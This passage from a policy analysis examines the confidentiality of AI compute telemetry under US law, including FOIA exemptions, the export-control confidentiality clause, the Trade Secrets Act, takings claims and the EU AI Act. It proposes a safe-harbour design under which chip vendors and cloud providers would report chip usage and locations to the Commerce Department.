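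The Court did not decide whether the promise was essential. Justice Department guidance does not currently require one when the data is submitted, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019) reports, and several courts have since taken the same view. A company that volunteers data should still ask for a written assurance, which takes little effort and avoids a dispute over whether one was needed.

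One customer's chip-hours, utilisation and chip locations should pass this test easily. But under a 2016 amendment, an agency can withhold them only if it also reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Trial courts disagree about whether that harm must be commercial or whether the loss of confidentiality is enough. Before releasing business data, an agency must normally warn the company that submitted it and consider its objections. The cloud provider would get that warning, so the customer might not learn of the planned release unless the provider passed it on.

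The Act covers only records that an agency has created or obtained. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data held by private researchers were not agency records, even though the government had funded the research and had a right to get the data. If Nvidia told BIS only that a chip had failed a location check, the underlying log would stay outside the Act.

### The export-control confidentiality clause

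Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information that another statute requires an agency to withhold. The Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), requires the Commerce Department to withhold information that it obtains in connection with a licence application, a reporting or record-keeping requirement, an enforcement activity or "other operations" under the Act.

Congress wrote a narrower version of the clause in 1979 that protected mainly licensing information. Commerce used it to withhold even the names of licence holders, because a competitor could combine them with other facts (*Lessner v. Department of Commerce*, Justia). In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit let Commerce keep relying on the clause although the statute containing it had expired. The current Act has no expiry date, so companies don't face the uncertainty that surrounds CISA 2015.

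The broader wording should cover the reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips going to US-headquartered companies if BIS receives certain reports. Whoever exports or transfers the chips submits these reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

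The clause doesn't mention voluntary submissions, so their protection depends on what they concern.

| Data that BIS holds | Does the export-control clause cover it? |
|---|---|
| Record of chip locations and end users under the June 2026 Chip Security Act text | Yes, because the text applies the clause expressly |
| The same record under the May 2025 bill | Arguable, because the bill does not mention the clause |
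| Reports under the November 2026 rule | Yes, as a reporting requirement |
| A vendor's voluntary tip about smuggled chips | Probably, as part of an enforcement activity |
| A provider's voluntary report of a lawful training run in Virginia | Doubtful, so the provider would rely on Exemption 4 |

The May 2025 bill directed Commerce only to "prioritize confidentiality" when requiring additional security mechanisms. That would be a weak basis for secrecy, since a 2009 law requires any newer statute to cite FOIA Exemption 3 expressly to qualify for it.

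A company can also lose protection by accident. BIS asks anyone commenting on the November rule to mark confidential pages, and it assumes a file is public unless the filename begins with the required prefix. A vendor that attached location data to a comment without following these instructions could make its customers' details public.

### Release in the national interest

The Secretary of Commerce may release protected information after deciding that release is in the national interest. The clause doesn't define "national interest" or require Commerce to warn anyone first. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention also allows release in the national interest, but the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section normally requires the government to give notice and then wait 30 days.

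A company would also struggle to contest the Secretary's decision in court. Companies usually challenge a release under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on court review of federal agencies. The export-control statute exempts Commerce's functions from those review provisions, and the June text would extend that exemption to the chip record. A court might still hear a constitutional claim or an argument that the Secretary had plainly exceeded the statute.

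Congress can also see the data. Commerce must give it to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the senior minority-party member asks. The committee may not disclose information that a company submitted "on a confidential basis" unless the full committee decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest, so a company has good reason to label every submission as confidential. But the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate or at hearings, so a customer would have little remedy if a senator disclosed its chip-hours there.

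### The Trade Secrets Act and infrastructure information

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold data but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, often does require it, by making it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. An employee who violates the Act can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job. Courts generally read the Act to cover at least the commercial information that falls under Exemption 4.

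The government can easily find legal authority to disclose the data. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) concludes that a general authorisation is enough, and lists subpoenas, congressional requests and some regulations as sources of it. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act and must use the Administrative Procedure Act instead, but export-control law largely closes that route.

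The protected critical infrastructure information programme offers stronger protection for a narrower set of data. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs it under a 2002 law. If a company voluntarily submits information about the security of critical infrastructure and expressly asks for protection, the information is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. If the company acted in good faith, nobody may use the information directly in a civil lawsuit without its consent. Other agencies may not use the information for unrelated regulation.

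A cloud provider could use the programme to report how an attacker might cut power to a data centre. But like CISA 2015, the programme would rarely cover information about smuggled chips or a lawful training run. The 2002 law also doesn't override the Stored Communications Act, so it protects submitted information but doesn't make it lawful to submit customer records. And the limit on regulatory use would make the programme unsuitable if BIS wanted to use the data to decide who may buy chips.

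### Lawsuits between private parties

A public-records exemption doesn't automatically keep data out of a lawsuit. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a court can order a party to disclose even trade secrets. The court usually limits who may see them, often to the other side's outside lawyers.

Congress can close this route with a strict enough rule. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), two local governments wanted address lists from the Census Bureau to challenge its population counts. The Supreme Court held that census law protected the lists from discovery and public-records requests. The export-control clause is looser because it requires Commerce to withhold information only from "public disclosure". A litigant could argue that giving the data to one law firm under a court's secrecy order is not public disclosure.

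Demanding the company's own copy is often simpler than getting the government's. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission obtain copies of census reports from a paper company's files, although the Census Bureau had to keep the originals secret. Congress protected those copies the following year, but the change covers only census reports. A rival suing the customer in the running example could subpoena the provider's copy of the report it sent to BIS. The Stored Communications Act would not block this for usage records, because it restricts their disclosure only when the recipient is a US governmental entity.

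### When disclosure takes property

A company whose secrets the government reveals may have a claim for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on its pesticides, and a later law let the agency use that data when assessing competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

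The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but Monsanto's claim depended on when it had submitted them. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that Monsanto marked as trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the new rules and still submitted the data so it could sell a registered pesticide.

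A company that reports chip locations under the June text would know from the start that the Secretary can release them in the national interest. Commerce would compare the company to Monsanto after 1978, especially if it reported in return for an export licence. A cloud provider required to report domestic training runs would have a stronger takings claim. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return, and renting out computers domestically looks more like selling raisins than like exporting controlled chips. In either case, the usual remedy is money, which the company would receive long after competitors had read the data.

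### Confidentiality under the EU's AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must also secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it. US export-control law has no comparable duty to delete.

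Article 78's protection has limits. The Commission publishes a list of the most capable general-purpose models, so a developer that gives notice of passing 10²⁵ operations may have its model named publicly. The list does not disclose trade secrets. The Commission and member states may also exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Article 78 covers only information that authorities obtain in applying the AI Act, so protection for a tip to a German customs office about smuggled chips would depend on German law and EU export rules.

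### Which other agencies can use the data?

The export-control clause barely restricts sharing within the US government. In its 1981 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the earlier version barred only release to the public, so Commerce could pass data to law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. President Carter had already directed Commerce to do this routinely. The department added that under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers standard forms and reporting rules, the receiving agency takes on the same secrecy duties. Those duties only limit whom the agency may tell, so they don't restrict its investigations.

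The current clause goes further. Agencies that enforce export controls must exchange information they need for that work, and Commerce may share with any other federal agency "on a case-by-case basis". In practice this treats the agencies differently:

- **Intelligence:** the FBI investigates export violations and is also part of the intelligence community, so it can receive the data in the ordinary course of enforcement.
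- **Immigration:** the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement enforces export law too. The clause does not stop the agency from using an administrator's login record in an immigration case.
- **Competition:** the Justice Department prosecutes smugglers and also enforces antitrust law. The Federal Trade Commission would need a case-by-case decision.
- **Tax:** so would the Internal Revenue Service, which might compare the location of a company's chips with the country where it reports its profits. Tax law strictly limits what the service can send back to Commerce.

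The Privacy Act restricts sharing of some records about individual US citizens and permanent residents, but it does not protect companies. If a provider reports weekly utilisation to help catch smugglers, the government could therefore use that data as evidence in a price-fixing investigation of the provider.

BIS can also use a report to penalise the company that made it. The enforcement section gives immunity only to individuals who claim the privilege against self-incrimination, and companies have no such privilege. CISA 2015, by contrast, largely bars regulators from using a company's indicators against its lawful activities.

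BIS does reduce penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Suppose the chip vendor had failed to check the buyer of 1,000 diverted chips worth $30 million. Under penalty guidelines that BIS revised in 2024, the starting point for an ordinary violation would be at most $15 million if the vendor disclosed it voluntarily and $30 million otherwise. To qualify for the lower figure, the vendor must usually come forward before BIS learns of the violation from someone else. The $15 million reduction is an incentive to report only for a vendor that expects to be caught otherwise.

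### One database of chip locations

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, warns that attackers could exploit a flaw in chips' location checks to find processors in military and infrastructure systems. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it the next year. A central record at BIS would also be a target, even if every chip were secure.

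The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs the protected infrastructure information programme, has already had a similar system hacked. In January 2024, hackers broke into its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. They got in through remote-access equipment made by Ivanti, days after the agency had ordered other departments to guard against flaws in the same products. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it warned companies that the hackers might have seen the files.

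Theft from a reporting system can also cause direct commercial harm. In 2016, hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took companies' unpublished earnings reports. Traders used them to make about $4.1 million, according to the commission's complaint. BIS itself had to replace hundreds of computers in 2006 after an attack through Chinese servers, though the Commerce Department said it had no evidence that the attackers took data.

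Anyone can find many large data centres using planning records and satellite images. The record that the June text allows would also show how many controlled chips each one holds and who uses them. If BIS stored failed location checks with it, a smuggler who gained access could see which of their chips BIS had noticed and move them before an inspector arrived. Under the June text, Commerce must give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops enhanced chip mechanisms, but the text sets no security standard for the record. BIS would have to follow the general federal rules on computer security, which already applied to the chemical plants' files.

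## What should a safe harbour for compute telemetry contain?

No bill or published proposal appears to specifically protect chip vendors and cloud providers that share data with a regulator. The closest official step was a January 2021 White House executive order, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, on which Commerce later based its proposed identity checks. The order told the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways to get cloud providers to share more information with each other and with the government. Their report, due by 16 September 2021, had to cover any liability protections "beyond those in existing law" that providers might need. Baker McKenzie's *US Government Issues Executive Order*, which gives that deadline, also pointed out that the order itself did not address privacy or added liability. The June 2026 text of the Chip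 Security Act published by the U.S. House of Representatives still had no immunity clause.

A design therefore has to draw on the laws that protect other companies. The design below combines elements of those laws, and no legislator or organisation appears to have proposed it as a whole.

### Should suppliers get immunity at all?

Researchers who study compute governance mostly propose duties for suppliers and say less about immunity. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and keep records. They want providers to verify some of what their largest customers do, and sometimes to cut a customer off. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that the most workable checks depend on private companies, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. If the government relies on companies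 this way, it seems unfair to make them pay damages for helping.

Some industry groups worry that tracking would reduce their foreign sales, although companies that support the Chip Security Act dispute this, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Immunity would not ease that worry and might make it worse, because a buyer in Malaysia would learn that its supplier can report it to Washington and that it can't sue the supplier for doing so.

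Civil-liberties critics object that a company protected from lawsuits has less reason to refuse an improper request or check a doubtful report, as they did when telephone companies were given immunity. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* also pointed to conflicts of interest, since Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, might have to report a start-up building a competitor to ChatGPT. In comments published by LawAI (2025), Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold call safe harbours that limit AI developers' ordinary tort liability "a risky bet" under uncertainty.

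Others prefer a mandate or a warrant to voluntary sharing. If providers only keep records for the government to subpoena, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's reading of the law would allow, someone outside the company has to justify each request. This works less well for smuggling, because BIS can't subpoena records about a customer it doesn't know exists, and the vendor often learns of the problem first.

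Immunity is easiest to defend when the law requires the report, because without it a company could be fined for not reporting and sued for reporting, and hardest to defend for tips about lawful conduct. There is also little evidence that the risk of lawsuits stops companies from sharing, as no measured drop in sharing followed the lapses in CISA 2015. The design below therefore requires a short usage report and protects it almost completely. It gives weaker protection to voluntary reports of suspected smuggling, and none to voluntary reports of lawful training runs.

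### Who is protected, and for which data?

The safe harbour should cover any vendor, reseller or cloud provider that registers with BIS beforehand, much as banks must notify FinCEN before they share information with each other. Protecting only Nvidia and the large clouds would leave out many of the companies that know where chips went. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few big distributors, which supply many small resellers. Registration gives BIS a contact and a chance to explain the rules, but a small reseller that has never registered would have no protection when it first suspects a buyer.

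An AI developer that runs its own data centre has no customer who could sue it over a usage report, so the law needs to give it a reporting duty but not this immunity. Without that duty, developers could avoid the rules by owning their chips. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use for the same reason.

| Tier | What the protection covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing records | The customer's legal name, country and company number | Staff names, login addresses, payment details |
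| Usage totals | Type and number of chips, chip-hours, dates | Utilisation, power readings, network traffic |
| Chip location | Serial number and whether the check passed; the likely country if it failed | The exact site |
| Contents | Nothing | Models, code and training data |

The law would also need an exception to the Stored Communications Act that covers exactly the fields on this list. Providers already record every protected usage figure for billing, so customers would find it harder to argue that Congress has made providers search on the government's behalf.

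If reports leave out utilisation, the regulator can only estimate how many operations a customer ran. The 69 million chip-hours in the running example amount to about 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, but could be as much as 2.5 × 10²⁶ at the theoretical peak. The regulator would have to ask the customer which figure is closer. Without the contents, the regulator also can't tell what the model does. Lu recommends narrow reporting but accepts that regulators face a trade-off between data that is easy to measure without invading privacy and data that is closely tied to risk. Reading contents on a large scale may not be a realistic alternative anyway. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether it would be legally or commercially viable, even with techniques that protect users' privacy.

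### What triggers a report?

For usage, reporting should be triggered by a fixed number of chip-hours, so that a report doesn't imply the customer is under suspicion. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes at least 27.8 million H100-hours, even if every chip runs at its theoretical peak. A provider that reports every customer above that figure can't miss a run of that size on its own H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, such a customer has spent more than $55 million, so there should be few of them. However, they would include companies that only serve finished models to users.

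The provider's counting period also affects which customers pass the threshold. A customer can pass it just by renting about 3,200 chips continuously if the provider counts over a year, but needs about 6,400 if it counts over 180 days. Under the shorter period, a customer with 6,000 chips could train a model of that size without ever appearing in a report, although the training would take about 16 months at 40% utilisation. Commerce would also need power to convert newer chips into H100-hours, and it could use that power to widen the duty.

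One failed location check should not be enough to trigger a report to BIS. *5G CATS* (2026) describes a method for checking a chip's location over a mobile network. In its simulations, honest chips sometimes failed a round even when the time limit was set at the 99.9th percentile of delays, so the method judges each chip on a series of misses. Suppose 100,000 honest chips each take one check a day and fail 0.1% of the time. If every miss triggered a report, BIS would receive 100 false reports a day. If the rule required three misses in a row, and the misses were independent, it would receive about one every 27 years. Real misses are not independent, because a broken cable stays broken until someone fixes it, so the vendor should also have a few days to ask the owner before reporting, although this would give a smuggler the same few days.

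Companies could also volunteer specific facts that point to an export violation, such as a buyer who asks for delivery to an empty warehouse.

### Which agency receives it?

BIS is the natural recipient for reports of failed location checks and suspected smuggling, but it doesn't oversee domestic AI training. Congress could direct usage reports to a separate office in the Commerce Department, which would share a report with BIS's investigators only if it was relevant to an export case. Customers who have done nothing wrong might accept this more readily than having their usage reported straight to an enforcement agency.

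The extra office would need staff, and BIS already has too few. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for BIS in fiscal 2027 would close its resource gap. They suggest an online platform to review export documents automatically. The same platform could accept both kinds of report.

### When does a company lose its protection?

A provider that files the compulsory usage form should lose its immunity only if it knowingly gives a false figure. The figure comes from its billing system, and a customer can correct an honest error with an invoice.

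Voluntary reports need a stricter standard, because a company might use one to hurt a rival. The company should have to believe in good faith that someone may have broken export law, and its report should set out the facts behind that belief. It should lose its immunity if it knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Unlike CISA 2015, the law should forgive an honest mistake about whether a report qualified. A judge could also require a customer who sues to offer specific evidence of bad faith before seeing the company's internal emails. That would spare honest companies a long lawsuit, but some customers with good claims would lose because the evidence they need is in those emails.

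The immunity has to cover contract and state-law claims, as banks' immunity does. But this takes away a promise of confidentiality that customers may have paid for, and some might move to foreign clouds. Congress could require providers to describe the reporting rule in every new contract and give existing customers 90 days' notice. Denying immunity to companies that break their own user agreements, as Senator Paul proposed in 2015, would protect customers better but leave many cloud providers with little immunity.

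The safe harbour should protect only the report itself. A provider that cuts off the customer should still have to justify that decision under the rental contract.

### What if the report exposes the company's own mistakes?

Vendors have another reason not to share monitoring data. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a chip maker is generally not responsible for what a reseller does with its chips unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Warning signs create a duty to inquire, and a company may not deliberately avoid learning about them. A failed location check could easily count as a warning sign, so a vendor that monitors its chips takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't.

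Full immunity from BIS enforcement would reward careless vendors. A narrower rule could stop BIS from using a vendor's prompt report of a diversion as proof that the vendor knew about it earlier, while leaving BIS free to prove this with other evidence. Some careless vendors would still escape a penalty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI developers, in which companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

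### What may the government keep and use?

A standard form can prevent much unnecessary disclosure if the immunity covers only the fields on the form. A provider that attaches a list of the customer's engineers, for example, would have no protection for the attachment. Commerce should also delete usage reports after two years unless they are needed for an investigation, although it would lose some evidence that later proves important.

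Agencies should be able to use the reports to enforce export controls, identify very large training runs and respond to threats to life. Export law now largely permits agencies to use the reports for tax, immigration or unrelated regulation, and the safe harbour should bar these uses. It should also state that exceeding the usage threshold is not evidence of wrongdoing.

To keep the data from rivals, the law should cite Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act and protect both the government's and the company's copies of the report from discovery. The underlying billing records would stay available to courts under the ordinary rules. Investigators of an unrelated fraud would therefore have to obtain those records separately, even if another agency already held the report.

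### How could rival clouds add up their figures?

A low threshold catches some split training runs but not all. If the customer in the running example divided its 20,000 chips equally between two clouds, it would pass the threshold of 27.8 million chip-hours at each cloud on day 116, before the run ended on day 145. If it divided them equally among three clouds, it would not pass the threshold at any of them until day 174, after the run had ended.

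An independent trustee could close that gap. Each cloud provider would send it the names and chip-hours of customers that had used at least a tenth of the threshold, and the trustee would alert Commerce when a customer's total across providers passed the threshold. If a customer split the run across three providers, the alert would come on about day 58. A customer would need about 25 providers to keep every share of the run below the trustee's one-tenth minimum.

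The antitrust exemption would cover sending these figures to the trustee and answering the trustee's questions. It would not let cloud providers see each other's figures, discuss prices or spare capacity, or agree to refuse a customer. So a provider that discovered something alarming couldn't rely on the exemption to warn a rival directly, and would have to wait for Commerce to act.

The trustee can add up figures only if it knows they concern the same customer. Comparing names would miss a company that rents through several subsidiaries, so providers would have to identify the parent company too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also notes that cloud records leave out chips that a developer owns and runs itself. Courts might treat a trustee that Congress created as part of the government, which is a good reason to limit it to adding up numbers.

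### What happens to a customer wrongly reported?

A provider can tell the customer the same day it files a usage report, because the report is not an accusation. If the report is about suspected smuggling, notice needs to be delayed. The government could have 180 days before the customer must be told, and a judge could extend that if notice would endanger an investigation. During the delay, a customer could spend months under suspicion without knowing why its licences had stalled.

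Once the customer knows about the report, it should be able to see it, apart from details that would expose an investigation, and get an answer to a correction request within 30 days. Avellar and Grunewald describe a check that could help the customer show that a report is wrong. BIS would pick chips by serial number and ask the owner to ship them to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already remove and replace faulty chips, and in one study of 1,056 GPUs, the operators replaced about 0.45% a year. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

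Correcting an error doesn't repay a customer that lost money because of it. If the reporting company lied or was reckless, the customer could sue it. If the report was honest but the government acted on it carelessly, the customer should have a claim against the government, though Congress would have to waive the government's usual immunity from such lawsuits. Taxpayers would then cover the loss, which the banking law leaves with the customer, and officials might hesitate to act in urgent cases.

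### Audits and an expiry date

Each year, the Commerce Department's inspector general should publish how many reports BIS received, how many led to an investigation and how many proved wrong. Congress would then know whether BIS was using the reports.

Someone also has to check the companies, and Avellar and Grunewald favour private auditors accredited by BIS, a system that doesn't exist yet. They also describe how inspections can fail. According to a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, their scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. To detect this, auditors would need access to the machines, so more people would know where the chips are.

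CISA 2015 shows the danger of short renewals. A seven-year term would give companies time to build a reporting system and Congress time to judge the results, but if the law turned out to be bad, customers would be subject to it for longer. The duty to report should expire on the same day as the immunity, so that no company has to report without protection. Reports filed before that day should stay protected.

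### Sharing answers instead of data

Technical design can keep some data out of the government's hands altogether, which leaves less for the law to protect.

BIS often needs only the yes-or-no result of a location check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a future chip that would measure its distance from a trusted server and confirm only that it was in an allowed area. Even the server might not learn which chip had contacted it. The chip is still a design, but researchers have tested the distance measurement it would use.

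*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) located rented GPUs without the vendor's help. A round trip between the nearest probe and an Nvidia B200 took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the chip within 79 kilometres of the probe. Combining 168 probes placed it within 44 kilometres of the data centre where the provider said it was. For an older V100, with fewer probes nearby, the figure was 270 kilometres. The method correctly rejected all 11 false locations for each chip. An earlier attempt with only 30 landmarks couldn't rule out Reykjavik for a machine supposedly in Sofia.

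The machines in these tests replied to the checks, but an uncooperative owner can switch a chip off or delay its replies, which makes it look farther away. A smuggler might also leave a machine at the approved site to relay the check to a chip elsewhere. In simulation only, *5G CATS* reduced the variation in delay to 2.6 milliseconds and rejected every round of a 300-kilometre relay. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But the method can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse.

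**Threshold alerts.** A provider's billing system can count chip-hours and send an alert only when a customer passes the limit. In the running example, the government would receive one report on day 58 instead of a weekly feed for the whole run, and nothing about customers below the limit. A rule this narrow would also be easier to defend against a constitutional challenge.

**Signed usage reports.** A provider could digitally sign its usage total so that Commerce could tell who issued the figure and whether anyone had changed it since. The signature wouldn't prove that the figure was right. A meter built into the chip would be harder for the provider to manipulate, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats such meters as proposals, while billing records are usable now.

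Automatic classifiers are less suitable as a trigger. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports 98.2% accuracy at recognising training from readings such as power and temperature, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest unfamiliar workloads. A customer past the threshold could volunteer these readings to show that it was only running finished models. The readings would be supporting evidence but not proof, since a customer disguising a training run would offer them too.

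### The running example under both sets of rules

| Event | Present law | Under the design |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign customer passes 27.8 million chip-hours on day 58 | The cloud provider generally can't volunteer this to BIS, which may have no reason to send a subpoena | The provider must file a usage form and tell the customer |
| The customer's own chips respond from an unlicensed country | The vendor can probably tell BIS, but has no general federal immunity | The vendor asks the customer, then reports with immunity if it acts in good faith |
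| The customer splits the run among three clouds | No cloud sees the whole run, and comparing records carries antitrust risk | The trustee alerts Commerce on about day 58 |
| A rerouted connection caused a false alarm, and the provider cut off the customer on day 100 | The customer can sue the provider over the suspension; a claim against the vendor is difficult | The same claim over the suspension, plus a right to correction and a possible claim against the government |
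| The customer has five administrators in Germany | Sending BIS their names and login addresses could break the GDPR | The form leaves them out |

The cloud provider's position would change most. It would report the customer's chip-hours 87 days before the run reaches 10²⁶ operations, whereas otherwise it would generally have to wait for a lawful demand. The vendor's position would change less, because it could probably have told BIS about the chips anyway.

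Commerce would know on day 58 that the customer might be training a very large model, but this law would give it no power to stop the run. It could ask what the customer was doing, and the customer could decline to answer. If Congress wanted Commerce to be able to do more, it would have to regulate the training itself.

The design would not change what European or Chinese law lets either company send to BIS.
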